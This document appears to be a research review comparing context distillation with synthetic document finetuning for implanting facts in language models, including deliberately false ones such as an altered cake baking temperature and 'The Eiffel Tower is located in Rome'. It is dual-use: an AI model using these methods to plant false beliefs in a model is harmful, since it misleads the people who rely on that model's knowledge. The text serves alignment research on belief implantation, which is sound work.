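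Training on sentences without a question raises a similar problem. Before a sentence has named its subject, a teacher with the Padma Bridge in its prompt already gives the bridge's name a higher probability than the student does. Training the student to match the teacher there would make it more likely to mention the bridge in any context. Padmanabhan and colleagues therefore count the loss only after the name has appeared. The masked tag in Slocum and colleagues' documents serves the same purpose. A question about cakes largely avoids this problem, because the subject is in the student's context before the loss begins.

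### From good manners to facts

Researchers first used the method to replace a prompt about behaviour. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used a 4,600-word prompt of fourteen conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. The prompt improved their models' behaviour but took up context space and computation in every conversation. To get the same effect without the prompt, they used a method they called context distillation.

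They considered finetuning on the prompt itself, and used a counting example to explain why this differs from prompting. If a model's prompt contains the numbers from 1 to 63, the model gives 64 a high probability of coming next. If the model is instead finetuned on that list and then given an empty prompt, it doesn't begin with 64. It has only become better at continuing such a list once somebody starts one. Finetuning on a text makes similar text more likely, while putting the text in a prompt makes whatever would follow it more likely. Similarly, finetuning a model on one description of the cake claim mainly teaches it to write that description, whereas distillation trains it to answer as a model would after reading the description.

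Askell and colleagues used existing text instead of writing special questions. Half of it was ordinary pretraining data, and half was questions and answers from the Stack Exchange websites. They ran their largest model, with 52 billion weights, over this text with the prompt in place. At each position they stored the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens and grouped all the others into a 51st category. They then trained models of every size to match these probabilities, so most of the students were smaller than their teacher.

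On many tests, the distilled models did about as well as prompted ones. People who talked to both slightly preferred the prompted model, choosing it in about 53% of comparisons. Distillation's advantage over finetuning on the prompt shrank considerably when both kinds of model got a short prompt with two example conversations. Generic text was apparently enough for this purpose, perhaps because politeness can affect almost any reply, while a fact about cakes affects very few.

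Snell and colleagues extended the method to tasks. Their teachers' prompts contained instructions with explanations, worked examples, or a request to reason step by step. For the training inputs, they suggested generating random strings by a rule, using existing unlabelled data, or having a language model write new inputs from a few samples. To teach addition of eight-digit numbers, they made up practice sums, had the teacher work through each one, removed the working, and trained the student to give the answer directly. In another experiment, they tested the student on ten language tasks without giving it instructions. On a measure of word overlap with the correct answers, the student scored 9.0 before distillation and 34.7 afterwards, while the teacher scored 43.4.

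Padmanabhan and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to use distillation from a prompted teacher to update facts. They wanted a model to use a new fact as well as repeat it. Existing methods could teach a model who the British prime minister was, but the model struggled to infer what he might do the next day. It could make such inferences when the fact was in the prompt, so training the unprompted model to imitate the prompted one seemed promising.

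Each description was a single sentence, such as a definition of ChatGPT as an AI chatbot by OpenAI. GPT-3.5 or the model itself wrote five short continuations of each definition, and the student trained on them for five passes. The facts were true but new to the models. One test required simple inferences. For example, after learning that *Dracula* is a horror drama, a model had to choose a word to complete "Dracula makes me", with "scared" among the options. The other test measured perplexity, or how badly a model predicts a text, on real Wikipedia sentences about the new subjects. The table gives the results for GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights.

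| Method | Correct inferences (%) | Correct on other subjects (%) | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 34.1 | 34.1 | 31.0 |
| Finetuning on the definition | 57.7 | 18.3 | 28.5 |
| Finetuning on the definition and GPT-3.5's continuations | 66.5 | 28.8 | 28.9 |
| Distillation with GPT-3.5's continuations | 65.9 | 32.5 | 25.3 |
| Definition in the prompt | 60.0 | 34.1 | 21.9 |

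Distillation and finetuning on the continuations performed about equally well on the simple inferences, but finetuning worsened answers about other subjects more. On the Wikipedia sentences, distillation achieved about 60% of the improvement that came from having the definition in the prompt, and finetuning achieved much less. Distillation also helped LLaMA-2-7B, the largest model tested, while finetuning all its weights made its predictions slightly worse.

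The comparison probably makes distillation look somewhat better than it is. When Padmanabhan and colleagues finetuned on the continuations, they kept the definition in the model's context. The model could use it to predict the rest of each sentence, which weakened the training signal for storing the information in its weights. Five continuations per subject are also far fewer than the tens of thousands of documents used in SDF.

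They also tried false facts, on 150 statements like "The Eiffel Tower is located in Rome", with the slightly larger GPT2-XL.

| Method | Score on the false statement | Score on paraphrases | Score on related facts that should stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 19.3 | 23.7 | 53.7 |
| Plain finetuning | 100.0 | 92.0 | 10.5 |
| Distillation | 79.3 | 68.0 | 22.8 |

Distillation taught the falsehoods less reliably than plain finetuning did. It also did less damage to the model's knowledge of related facts, but still a lot. The results on true facts were quite different. The researchers suggest that a blatantly false statement may disturb more of what a model knows than a true statement about something new. The experiment comes close to the missing comparison between the two methods, but it didn't finetune on a large set of varied documents, and GPT2-XL is a small model from 2019 that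 its developers hadn't trained as an assistant. Still, it shows that success with newspaper articles may not carry over to egregious falsehoods.

Kujanpää and colleagues later used whole passages instead of single sentences, and questions instead of continuations. They found that distillation worked better than ordinary finetuning on the same questions.

### What the questions leave out

The method's main weakness is that the student can learn only what affects the teacher's predictions on the training text. The full cake description also includes a quarter cup of vanilla extract and some vinegar. If every training question is about ovens, the teacher will rarely mention either ingredient, and the two models' predictions will rarely differ because of them. The student may then recommend baking at 450°F but still suggest a teaspoon of vanilla. A researcher can guard against this by generating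 questions about each key fact, as the document pipeline generates documents about each one.

In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) give an idea of how large the gap can be. They distilled short passages into a model with 2 billion weights, using either generated questions or the test question itself. They report the score as a fraction of the same model's score with the passage in its prompt.

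| Training questions for each passage | Score |
|---|---|
| The test question itself | 0.988 |
| 100 generated questions | 0.650 |
| 50 generated questions | 0.601 |
| 20 generated questions | 0.506 |

When the student trained on the test question itself, it almost matched the prompted model. When it trained on 20 other questions about the same passage, it got only about half as far. More questions helped, but each doubling raised the score by less than 0.1. Part of the gap may be due to the small size of the LoRA add-on rather than poor coverage of the passage, since a student trained on one question has to store only one answer. Charakorn and colleagues expect that hundreds or thousands of questions would do considerably better. Even 100 questions took more than ten minutes per passage, which is too slow for their goal of updating a model almost instantly but would hardly matter to someone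 implanting a single false fact.

Kujanpää and colleagues used more questions, generating 30 for each of 1,000 test questions on about 200 passages, or roughly 150 per passage of 1,200 to 1,800 tokens. The model that wrote them hadn't seen the test questions, but with so many, some were bound to cover the same details. Using a model specially trained to write questions improved the results slightly when they generated larger numbers of questions, which they attribute to better coverage of the facts.

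The kind of question matters as well. Eyuboglu and colleagues compared one general request for a question with five kinds of request, including ones for summaries, practical uses and creative tasks. Mixing the five kinds raised accuracy on questions about long medical records from 43.6% to 48.4%, and the Kalamang translation score from 24.1 to 32.0. It made no clear difference on questions about scientific papers, perhaps because those questions need less reasoning.

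The benchmark *AutoDataBench* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI systems write these questions. The systems must use distillation to teach Talkie, a model pretrained only on English text published before 1931, about people and events from the 1930s to the 2020s. The loss and training settings are fixed, so the systems can change only the passages, questions and answers. Of seven leading systems, Kimi-3 ranked first overall on this task and two others combined, mainly because it did so well at teaching Talkie new facts.

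Badly chosen inputs can also teach the student to respond to the wrong cue. Snell and colleagues trained a student to do a task when given the task's number, so that "[0]" might mean judging the sentiment of a text. Each number always came with the same kind of text, such as film reviews, so the student could tell which task to do from the text alone. When they paired a text with a different number, the student still did the task that usually went with the text 61% of the time. Mixing the kinds of text during training cut this to 16%. Similarly, a student that learns the cake claim only from short quiz questions could answer "450" only in that format and still write 350 in recipes.

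There is some evidence that coverage matters less than this suggests. Padmanabhan and colleagues replaced the continuations about each subject with unrelated sentences about other subjects, adding only the right name in front. Distillation still achieved about three quarters of its usual improvement in perplexity. When they kept the right continuations but used the wrong definition, the model got worse. So most of the information came from the teacher's probabilities, not the text. This makes sense because a soft target covers the whole vocabulary. After the words "Padma Bridge", the teacher raises the probability of many words related to rivers and Bangladesh, including words that aren't in the training sentence. But each definition was one sentence long, so nearly any sentence with the name in it would bring out most of the content. A few sentences mentioning cakes would probably not do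 the same for several paragraphs about butter, vanilla and oven temperatures.

Even with good questions, the student can only learn to state the fact as reliably as the prompted teacher does. If the teacher answers "450" only 30% of the time, training stops raising the student's score for "450" once the student also gives that answer 30% of the time. This is a realistic worry for false facts, since even the best prompts Slocum and colleagues found often failed when somebody challenged the model. If the training questions include such challenges, a student that matches its teacher perfectly will learn to back down too.

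## Should the student train on the teacher's answers or on its own?

In distillation, the teacher, a model that has read the description, usually writes the training answers, but the student can also write them. Researchers call training on the teacher's text off-policy and training on the student's own text on-policy.

The usual argument for on-policy training is that it lets the student train on its own mistakes. A student that trains on the teacher's answers nearly always sees "450" after "preheat the oven to". If it later writes "350" to a user, it has to continue from text unlike what it trained on, and further mistakes become more likely as the answer gets longer. This mismatch is called exposure bias. In on-policy training, the student writes "350" while it is still training, and the teacher's next-token probabilities show how a model with the description would continue from there,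 perhaps by correcting the number. This seems useful for teaching a false fact, since the student's most likely mistake is to give the old answer.

New facts are nonetheless a hard case for training on the student's own answers, because a student that doesn't know a fact rarely writes sentences where it matters. For example, a student that hasn't learned a new fact about baking still writes about soft butter and a teaspoon of vanilla when asked for a cake recipe, and the teacher can only give feedback on that text. The published results conflict, partly because most on-policy methods change the loss as well as who writes the training text.

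### Reversing the divergence

On-policy methods usually swap the two models in the divergence. With *P* for the teacher's probabilities and *Q* for the student's, the loss at one position becomes

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_v Q(v) \log \frac{Q(v)}{P(v)}$$

This is the reverse KL divergence, and the divergence from teacher to student is the forward KL divergence. The reverse version suits on-policy training because it averages over the student's probabilities, and the student's own text is sampled from those probabilities.

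*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* gives a second reason. The forward divergence penalises a student for giving low probability to anything the teacher might say, so a student too weak to match the teacher may spread its probability over many tokens. The reverse divergence mainly penalises answers the teacher would be unlikely to give, so the student can concentrate on one good answer. This probably matters less when the student and teacher start as the same model.

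The cake example shows the drawback. The table uses the same invented probabilities as before.

| Next token | Teacher | Student | Contribution to the reverse divergence | Slope, reverse | Slope, forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 0.90 | 0.01 | −0.045 | −0.07 | −0.89 |
| 350 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 2.797 | +0.19 | +0.90 |
| Other | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.009 | −0.12 | −0.01 |

The reverse divergence is about 2.74 nats, compared with 3.91 in the forward direction. Almost all of it comes from "350", which the student considers likely and the teacher doesn't. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* derives the slope for the student's score:

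$$\frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P)}{\partial z_v} = Q(v)\left[\log \frac{Q(v)}{P(v)} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P)\right]$$

The factor *Q(v)* at the front makes the slope small for any token the student considers unlikely. For "450" the slope is 0.01 × (−4.50 − 2.74), or about −0.07, which is about a twelfth of its size in the forward direction. Training lowers "350", but it raises the other temperatures more than it raises "450". Early in training, the student may become less sure of 350°F without learning what to say instead.

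This problem gets worse as the student's probability for the fact falls. If the student gave "450" a probability of 0.01% and the probability taken from it went to "350", the reverse slope would shrink to about −0.001, while the forward slope would be −0.90. The weakness disappears once the student has partly learned the fact. When the student gives "450" 30% and "350" 66%, the reverse slope is −0.74 and the forward slope is −0.60. Both divergences reach zero only when the two models agree, so the paper describes the problem as slow learning within a limited training budget and doesn't claim that the reverse divergence leads to a different final result.

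### When the student's text misses the fact

Whether the teacher or the student writes the training text has a separate effect, which depends on the length of the new information. If the new information is a single token, the choice may hardly matter. The student already writes "preheat the oven to" by itself, and with soft targets the loss at the next position covers the whole vocabulary, so training can raise the probability of "450" even if the student goes on to write "350".

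Longer pieces of information are harder to teach with on-policy training. Suppose the student has to learn that Dr. Elena Marconi discovered the Fibonacci pattern in trading. If it begins its answer with "Dr. Robert", the teacher's next probabilities are for words that could follow "Robert". The student can't learn to write "Marconi" after "Elena" until it has started writing "Elena". On-policy training therefore has to teach the answer from front to back, while an answer written by the teacher trains the student on every part of the name at once.

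*Adaptive-Policy Distillation* separates the two effects by testing all four combinations of answer author (teacher or student) and loss. The teacher's prompt listed 64 keys, each with a random code, and the student, Qwen3-1.7B, had to give the code for a key. The codes were 2 to 128 characters long and drew on 2 to 62 different characters. Each training run lasted 400 steps.

With fairly short codes made of digits, both students that used the forward divergence learned the codes within 100 steps, while both that used the reverse divergence were still improving at step 400. Codes drawn from more characters are harder to guess, and the reverse divergence increasingly failed on them, whether or not the student wrote the training text. With the forward divergence, students that trained on correct codes did well at every length, but students that trained on their own text failed once codes exceeded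 a few dozen tokens.

Longer codes are also less probable overall, so the researchers compared 23-token and 64-token codes to which the untrained model assigned about the same low probability. On-policy training with the forward divergence succeeded on the 23-token codes but failed on the 64-token ones. It succeeded on other 64-token codes that were more probable, so both length and improbability affect whether this training works.

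*Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* describes a similar pattern with its invented-word facts. The student was Qwen3-4B, and the answers were 4, 8, 16 or 32 tokens long, with eight facts for each length. Training ran for 200 passes through the facts. Off-policy training quickly taught answers of every length. On-policy training began to succeed first on the 4-token answers, then on 8, 16 and 32, and the longest answers still lagged at the end. The paper attributes the delay to training on the student's own text. But its on-policy method used the reverse divergence by default, so the loss may explain some of the delay.

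On-policy training can also fail completely. In *EDGE-OPD*, Lazaridis, Bates and colleagues (2026) tried to teach Nemotron-3-Nano-4B that its name was EdgeRunner AI, using a teacher whose prompt included a paragraph saying so. After ordinary on-policy training, the student never gave the new name when asked questions like "Who are you?". Their loss made the problem worse because it compared the two models' probabilities only for the token the student had written. On average this pushes the student in the same direction as the reverse divergence, but a student that never writes "EdgeRunner" is never pushed towards it.

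The remedy supports this explanation. Lazaridis and colleagues had the student write half of its training answers with the paragraph in its prompt, then removed the paragraph when computing the student's side of the loss. At their best points in training, these students gave the new name 52% to 67% of the time. Restricting the loss to tokens that the paragraph had made more likely didn't raise this rate.

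Of the recent on-policy studies discussed here, this is the only one where the new claim clearly replaces an answer the model already gives. None of them taught a false fact about the outside world.

### Real documents

Random codes are an extreme case, since the student can already predict most of the words in a sentence about cakes. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* therefore also used 20 research papers on language processing and 20 biomedical articles. For each document, the researchers separately trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on roughly 600 to 1,300 questions, then tested them on about 100 new questions without the document. For both models and both document sets, on-policy training with the reverse divergence did worse than every method that trained on a fixed set of teacher answers, including ordinary finetuning.

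For Llama on the biomedical articles, the researchers again varied the loss independently of whether the teacher or the student wrote the training answers. The model could list up to five answers to a question, and it scored 1 if the first was correct, 1/2 if the second was, and so on.

| Who writes the training answers | Reverse divergence | Forward divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.324 | 0.450 |
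| Teacher, with new answers throughout training | 0.310 | 0.464 |
| Teacher, with one fixed set of answers | not tested | 0.399 |

The untrained model scored 0.151 without the article in its prompt and 0.748 with it. Changing the loss made a much larger difference than changing whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text. With the forward divergence, a student trained on its own text scored within 0.014 of one trained on fresh teacher answers, and better than one trained on the same teacher answers in all ten passes.

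The reverse divergence therefore seems to explain most of the poor result for standard on-policy training. The correct answers in this test were single names or short terms, so the front-to-back problem was unlikely to appear. A fact that takes a paragraph to explain might behave more like the long codes. The comparison also measures learning within a fixed budget, and language models wrote most of the test questions.

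### Results in favour of on-policy training

*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* reports gains on most of its tasks. In some experiments, the teacher's prompt contained notes that a model had written after working on maths problems or playing simple text games. One note was that a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 9. In other experiments, the prompt contained instructions for answering medical questions or judging whether a statement was unsafe. The off-policy students trained on the teacher's text with the forward divergence, and the on-policy students trained on their own text with the reverse divergence.

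| Task | Student | Untrained (%) | Off-policy (%) | On-policy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 78.5 | 79.7 |
| Crossing a frozen lake with holes | Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3 | 22.9 | 26.5 |
| Pushing a box to a target | Qwen3-4B | 9.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| Medical questions | Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Judging safety | Llama 3.2 3B | 30.7 | 83.3 | 83.1 |

Most of the gains are small. The frozen-lake scores varied by several points between runs, and for the maths and game tasks the researchers picked the point in training with the highest test accuracy, which makes the trained scores look better than they would on fresh data. The table also can't show whether the gains came from changing who wrote the training answers or from changing the loss, because both changed together.

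Gains like these are also doubtful evidence that a student has absorbed information. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* tested this on maths problems with Qwen3-8B by replacing the correct solution in the teacher's prompt with a wrong solution or a solution to another problem. On-policy training still helped substantially. Telling the teacher to commit to one approach and not backtrack raised average accuracy by 16.9 points, while giving it the correct solution raised accuracy by 10.6. At least part of the benefit in maths seems to come from answering more decisively, which can't teach a student a new fact such as an invented name.

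Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, provide better evidence about facts. They took Wikipedia articles on natural disasters in 2025, about 200,000 tokens in total, and had GPT-5 write questions and answers about them. The disasters happened after the training cutoff of the student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each question, the teacher's prompt contained both the article and the answer, while the student wrote its own reply without either.

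| Method | Every detail correct (%) | Correct on indirect questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0 | 0 |
| Next-token training on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| Finetuning on the questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| On-policy distillation | 89 | 98 |
| Correct article in the prompt | 91 | 100 |

The indirect questions, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid in 2025, depended on the new facts without mentioning them. On these questions, on-policy distillation nearly matched a model that had the right article in its context, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that students can't learn new facts from their own text.

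Much of this comes from having the answer in the teacher's prompt. When the prompt contained only the article, the student got every detail right on 75% of questions after on-policy distillation, compared with 80% after ordinary finetuning on the answers. A teacher with the answer in its prompt can give sharper probabilities than one that has to find it in an article. Someone implanting a false fact could easily do the same by adding a reference answer for each question to the description in the teacher's prompt. This might also help when a teacher doesn't readily answer as if a false description were true, though nobody seems to have tested it.

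The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy training either, since finetuning used hard targets and text written by GPT-5. Shenfeld and colleagues compared training on the student's own text with training on text from the same teacher, but only on a task that required choosing the right call to a software tool. On-policy distillation did best, followed by finetuning on the teacher's answers and distillation on a fixed set of them, which both did better than finetuning on the original examples. Before this training, the student could already solve 42% of these tasks, whereas it knew none of the disaster facts.

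The method took about 2.5 times as much computation as finetuning and four times as long, because the student has to write new answers during training. Some students also began their replies with phrases like "Based on the text", copied from the teacher, even though only the teacher had a text in its prompt. Leaving the first few tokens of each reply out of the loss mostly fixed this.

### Why the studies disagree

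One likely reason is how often the student already produces what it is supposed to learn before training. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* tested this by having three models attempt each maths problem 128 times and grouping the problems by success rate. On-policy training did better on problems that the student already solved more than 60% of the time. On problems it never solved, off-policy training helped a lot and on-policy training very little. The same was true of unsolved problems held out of training. A student that says "450" once in a hundred answers is close to the never-solved case, where on-policy training helped very little.

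A low success rate doesn't always prevent on-policy learning. The student in the frozen-lake game won only 6% of the time before training, and on-policy training still did slightly better. But that game has only four possible moves, so the student often makes each of them, and its own games probably reach many of the positions the teacher's advice covers. A student learning a fact that includes an invented surname may never write the necessary words.

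The loss probably explains another part of the disagreement. Shenfeld and colleagues present their method with the reverse divergence but say the forward one worked best in practice. The paper gives the gradient formula only for the reverse version, so it is not entirely clear which one produced the results on disasters. If it was the forward version, their success would fit with the biomedical results, where on-policy training worked fairly well once it used that loss. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* used the reverse divergence for advice and instructions, where the student needs fewer unlikely words. It also computed the loss only over the 256 tokens that the student considered most likely, so the calculation could have left out a rare name.

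The studies also used different teachers. Shenfeld and colleagues slowly updated the teacher towards the student's current weights, and found that a frozen teacher did worse. The teacher in *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* stayed frozen and was given only the document. No study has varied all of these choices on one set of facts, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

### Letting the teacher step in

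Several methods try to keep most of the student's own text and bring in the teacher only where the student lacks the information. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*, for example, calculates a number between 0 and 1 at each position, called a gate:

$$g_t = 1 - e^{-\kappa_t/\tau}$$

Here $\kappa_t$ is the forward divergence at that position, and $\tau$ is a setting the researcher chooses. The next token comes from a mixture that gives the teacher's probabilities weight $g_t$ and the student's weight $1-g_t$. The loss mixes the forward and reverse divergences in the same proportions.

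In the cake example, the models' predictions agree on "preheat the oven to", so the gate stays at zero and the student generates these words itself. At the oven temperature, the divergence is 3.91 nats. With τ = 3, the gate opens to about 0.73, and the chance that the text contains "450" rises from 1% to about 66%. The rest of the answer can then continue from the right number. As the student learns the fact, the divergence shrinks and the gate closes.

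A small amount of help from the teacher produced most of the gain. On the biomedical articles, Llama's score rose from 0.324 to 0.444 when the teacher supplied only 2–3% of the probability, and to 0.486 with the best setting. A constant gate of 0.25, which matched the average of the best setting but did not depend on where the models disagreed, reached 0.445. The method had the highest average score with both models and on both document sets, although its lead over training on fresh teacher answers was not statistically clear for Llama on the biomedical articles.

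Methods designed for a large teacher and a small student may not correct the student often enough. In speculative knowledge distillation, the student writes and the teacher replaces any token that isn't among the teacher's 25 most likely choices. When *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* applied this method to two copies of the same model, the teacher replaced at most 1% of the tokens. In the cake example, the teacher would leave "350" in place because it is still among the prompted teacher's likely choices.

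*Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* proposes having the teacher rewrite the student's answer one passage at a time. The model compares the answer with feedback, such as a correct solution, and marks the passage where the answer goes wrong. The teacher rewrites only that passage, starting from the student's own preceding words, and the student trains on the rewritten part. This raised Qwen3-8B's average on eight maths tests to 48.0%, compared with 42.4% for the best competing method. The researchers didn't try it on their invented-word facts. For the cake claim, the passage would be easy to find because it would start at the wrong temperature.

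The simplest mixture is to train first on the teacher's answers and then on the student's own. By the second stage, the student gives the new information a reasonable probability, so the reverse divergence should no longer be so weak. In *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*, starting from a finetuned student raised the scores of standard on-policy training by 0.08 to 0.13. For Qwen3-8B, the second stage improved on finetuning alone on both document sets. For Llama, it added almost nothing to the score on the research papers and lowered the score on the biomedical articles from 0.446 to 0.409.

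## Which method teaches a fact faster and more reliably?

No published study seems to have compared document finetuning with distillation for teaching models the same false facts. Sutradhar and Roger come fairly close, but they compare ordinary synthetic document finetuning (SDF) with another kind of document finetuning. The best evidence on distillation's speed comes from true facts, which models learn faster through distillation than through finetuning on the same questions. Finetuning on tens of thousands of varied documents would be harder for distillation to beat.

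"Faster" can also mean several things: fewer training steps, fewer tokens of training text, less computation (including the computation used to generate that text), or less of the researcher's time. Training steps are the least useful measure because a step covers 4 examples in Kujanpää and colleagues' main runs and 64 in Sutradhar and Roger's.

### Distillation and finetuning on the same questions

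Kujanpää and colleagues trained three chat models: Llama-3-8B and the 3- and 14-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5. For each of four sources (Wikipedia, the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon), they tested the trained models on 1,000 questions about roughly 200 passages, without showing them the passages. The original Llama-3-8B also graded the answers, and a manual check suggested that about 2% of its grades were clearly wrong.

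The finetuning baseline used question-answer pairs. The distilled and finetuned models trained on the same 30,000 generated questions per source, with the same LoRA size and training time. The original model wrote the answers for both with the passage in its prompt, but the distilled model trained on soft targets and the finetuned model on hard ones.

They also tested retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which requires no training. For each question, a search program finds the seven most relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four sources.

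| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.6 | 31.6 | 22.5 |
| Finetuning on questions and answers | 80.7 | 81.8 | 72.5 |
| Distillation | 88.4 | 87.7 | 79.2 |
| Untrained, with retrieval | 89.2 | 90.1 | 86.8 |

Distillation beat finetuning for every model on every source, by 5 to 10 percentage points. It nearly matched retrieval for the two larger models but not for the smallest. A variant for Llama did slightly better than retrieval on three of the four sources. This variant used 200 generated questions per test question instead of 30, a single pass through them, and some general training data to protect the model's other abilities.

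Distillation's lead over ordinary finetuning depends heavily on the loss function. When Kujanpää and colleagues used the reverse divergence without flattening the probabilities, the distilled Llama scored within two points of the finetuned one on every source. With the forward divergence and no flattening, distillation kept most of its lead. These students all trained on the teacher's answers, so the result supports the earlier evidence that the reverse divergence is a poor choice for teaching new facts, whether the teacher or the student writes the text.

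Llama-3-8B scored slightly lower on all four sources when trained on answers from the 70B version of Llama than when trained on its own. Kujanpää and colleagues suspect that the student spends part of its training imitating the larger model's style. A larger model's answers may also give the student less to learn. Before training, the divergence between teacher and student averaged 1.49 on the student's own answers, compared with 1.06 on answers by a 72B version of Qwen2.5. Only the 3B model, which struggled to write good training data, gained from a larger model's answers.

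They then sorted the large Qwen model's answers by this initial divergence and trained Llama on one fifth of them at a time. Llama scored 66.8% on the New York Times questions after training on the fifth with the lowest divergence, 84.1% after the second-highest fifth, and 79.8% after the highest. So a researcher could probably save training time by discarding answers on which the description hardly changes the teacher's predictions.

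Distillation also did better than finetuning when a question required combining information from two paragraphs. HotpotQA is a set of such questions, but each training question covered only one paragraph. With 100 training questions per paragraph, distilled Llama answered 73.7% correctly, finetuned Llama 68.9%, and the untrained model 53.0%. Retrieval did better than all three, at 79.5%.

### How much data and time the lead is worth

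Kujanpää and colleagues varied the number of questions generated for the New York Times passages. Llama answered 38.2% of the test questions correctly before training.

| Generated questions per test question | Questions per passage (approximate) | Distillation (%) | Finetuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27 | 83.0 | 72.4 |
| 10 | 53 | 89.0 | 78.6 |
| 50 | 266 | 95.5 | 89.1 |
| 100 | 532 | 96.5 | 91.3 |
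| 200 | 1,064 | 96.8 | 93.3 |

Distillation achieved about three quarters of its eventual improvement with the first 27 questions per passage. With 20 generated questions per test question, distillation scored 93.0%, about the same as finetuning with 200, so it needed roughly a tenth of the data to reach that score.

A distillation step takes longer than a finetuning step because the teacher also has to process the text. Kujanpää and colleagues measured accuracy every 15 minutes of training to see whether this cancels distillation's advantage. They gave distillation 30 generated questions per test question and finetuning 200, so that both would end at a similar accuracy.

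| Training time | Distillation (%) | Finetuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 58.5 | 41.0 |
| 1 hour | 87.8 | 78.1 |
| 2 hours | 91.8 | 88.5 |
| 2 hours 45 minutes | 93.0 | 91.3 |

Distillation passed 90% after about an hour and a half, and finetuning after two and a half hours. Distillation's lead is larger when measured in training steps, since its steps are slower. The lead also grows if one includes the work of writing the training data, because finetuning used nearly seven times as many questions and answers. The main distillation run lasted 24 hours and reached 93.6% on the same test, so the score seems to have risen by less than a point over most of that time.

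### A weak test of training on documents

These results are for finetuning on questions and answers, which differs from SDF. Kujanpää and colleagues also trained a Llama baseline on documents, using next-token prediction on overlapping pieces of the original passages. This baseline averaged 46.5%, only 11 points above the untrained model and far below distillation.

We can conclude very little about SDF from this, because the amounts of text differ so much. The passages from one source contain 250,000 to 370,000 tokens, and the model went through them three times. Ignoring the overlap, that is roughly 5,000 training tokens per passage. SDF typically uses 20 million for one description, about 4,000 times as many. The baseline also lacked the variety of SDF's documents, and more passes wouldn't have made up for that, since longer training made the model overfit to the passages.

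Shenfeld and colleagues used a similarly weak baseline, next-token training on news about disasters, and it did even worse. Finetuning matched distillation on simple inferences when Padmanabhan and colleagues trained a small model on five generated continuations of each definition. So distillation's large lead over training on raw documents could shrink or disappear if the documents are varied enough.

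### Learning from three examples

*SIEVE* (Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia, 2026) describes a form of distillation in which a person has to supply "as few as three" example questions. The student still trains on thousands of questions, up to 16,000 in the paper's experiments, all generated by a language model.

Asawa and colleagues first have a model split the description into separate statements. A base model then picks a few statements that belong together, and a chat model writes a question to which they apply, using the three examples to guide the format. The selection step uses a base model because chat models kept choosing almost the same statements and left much of the description uncovered.

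The chat model then decides whether each statement in the list is necessary for answering the question. The teacher answers with only the necessary statements in its prompt, and the student trains to match the teacher's probabilities for the 100 most likely tokens at each position. This is ordinary distillation, except that the teacher has a shorter and more relevant prompt.

Asawa and colleagues tested this mainly with Qwen3-8B on three tasks: pricing a shopping cart under 30 discount rules, applying about 20,000 tokens of rules on basketball trades, and translating Kalamang from a 50,000-token grammar book and set of example sentences. The student improved with more generated questions, and roughly matched or exceeded a model with the whole text in its prompt. It also did better than a student trained on the same number of generated questions by a teacher that always saw the full text,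 so the teacher's shorter prompts account for at least some of the gain.

The method saves human effort partly by using more computation. Checking 30 rules for each of 16,000 questions takes 480,000 yes-or-no decisions before training starts. For long texts, the model can check several statements at once.

None of these tasks tests a false fact. In the cake example, the method might give the teacher only the statement about oven temperature when the question is about ovens. That could help the teacher use the right detail, but it would also remove the explanations that make a false claim more plausible. Shorter prompts could therefore give worse results when the claim contradicts what the teacher learned in training.

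### More documents and larger models

SDF has no fixed number of documents at which a model learns a fact. In Wang and colleagues' tests, belief kept rising with the number of documents. Their usual 40,000 may be more than a plausible claim needs and too few for an egregious one.

Sutradhar and Roger report a much lower figure, with little benefit beyond about 100 documents per fact. But they trained their model to accept whatever fact its prompt contains, and they tested it on facts that the training documents did not cover.

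A larger model might resist false facts because it knows more, or learn them more easily because it learns everything more easily. Wang and colleagues tested this by implanting their four egregious facts, the hardest kind to implant, in Claude Haiku 3, Haiku 3.5 and a later version of Sonnet 3.5. Belief stayed about the same as the models became more capable. The researchers repeated the test on OpenAI's GPT models and on a set of models that differed only in size. In every case, scores on the two tests that set the false claim against the true one stayed level or rose.

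This is encouraging for SDF, but the strongest Claude model in the comparison came out in 2024. Wang and colleagues say that more advanced models might recover the truth by introspecting, by knowing about the technique, or by understanding the world better. Sutradhar and Roger, whose largest model had 27 billion parameters, raise a similar concern about their own method.

Model size may also affect how far a new belief spreads. *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a LessWrong post on two small models, reports that a 3B model consistently extended the new belief to related claims but also changed beliefs that should have stayed the same. An 8B model changed those beliefs less, but it did not always extend the new one very far.

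Larger models seem to learn true facts from distillation better than smaller ones do. In the results from Kujanpää and colleagues, the distilled 14B model without retrieval reached 97% of the untrained 14B model's score with retrieval, compared with 91% for the 3B model. It is unclear whether this would hold for false facts, because a larger student also has a larger teacher. A more capable teacher may be better at drawing conclusions from its prompt, but also at noticing that the prompt is wrong.

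### What one fact costs

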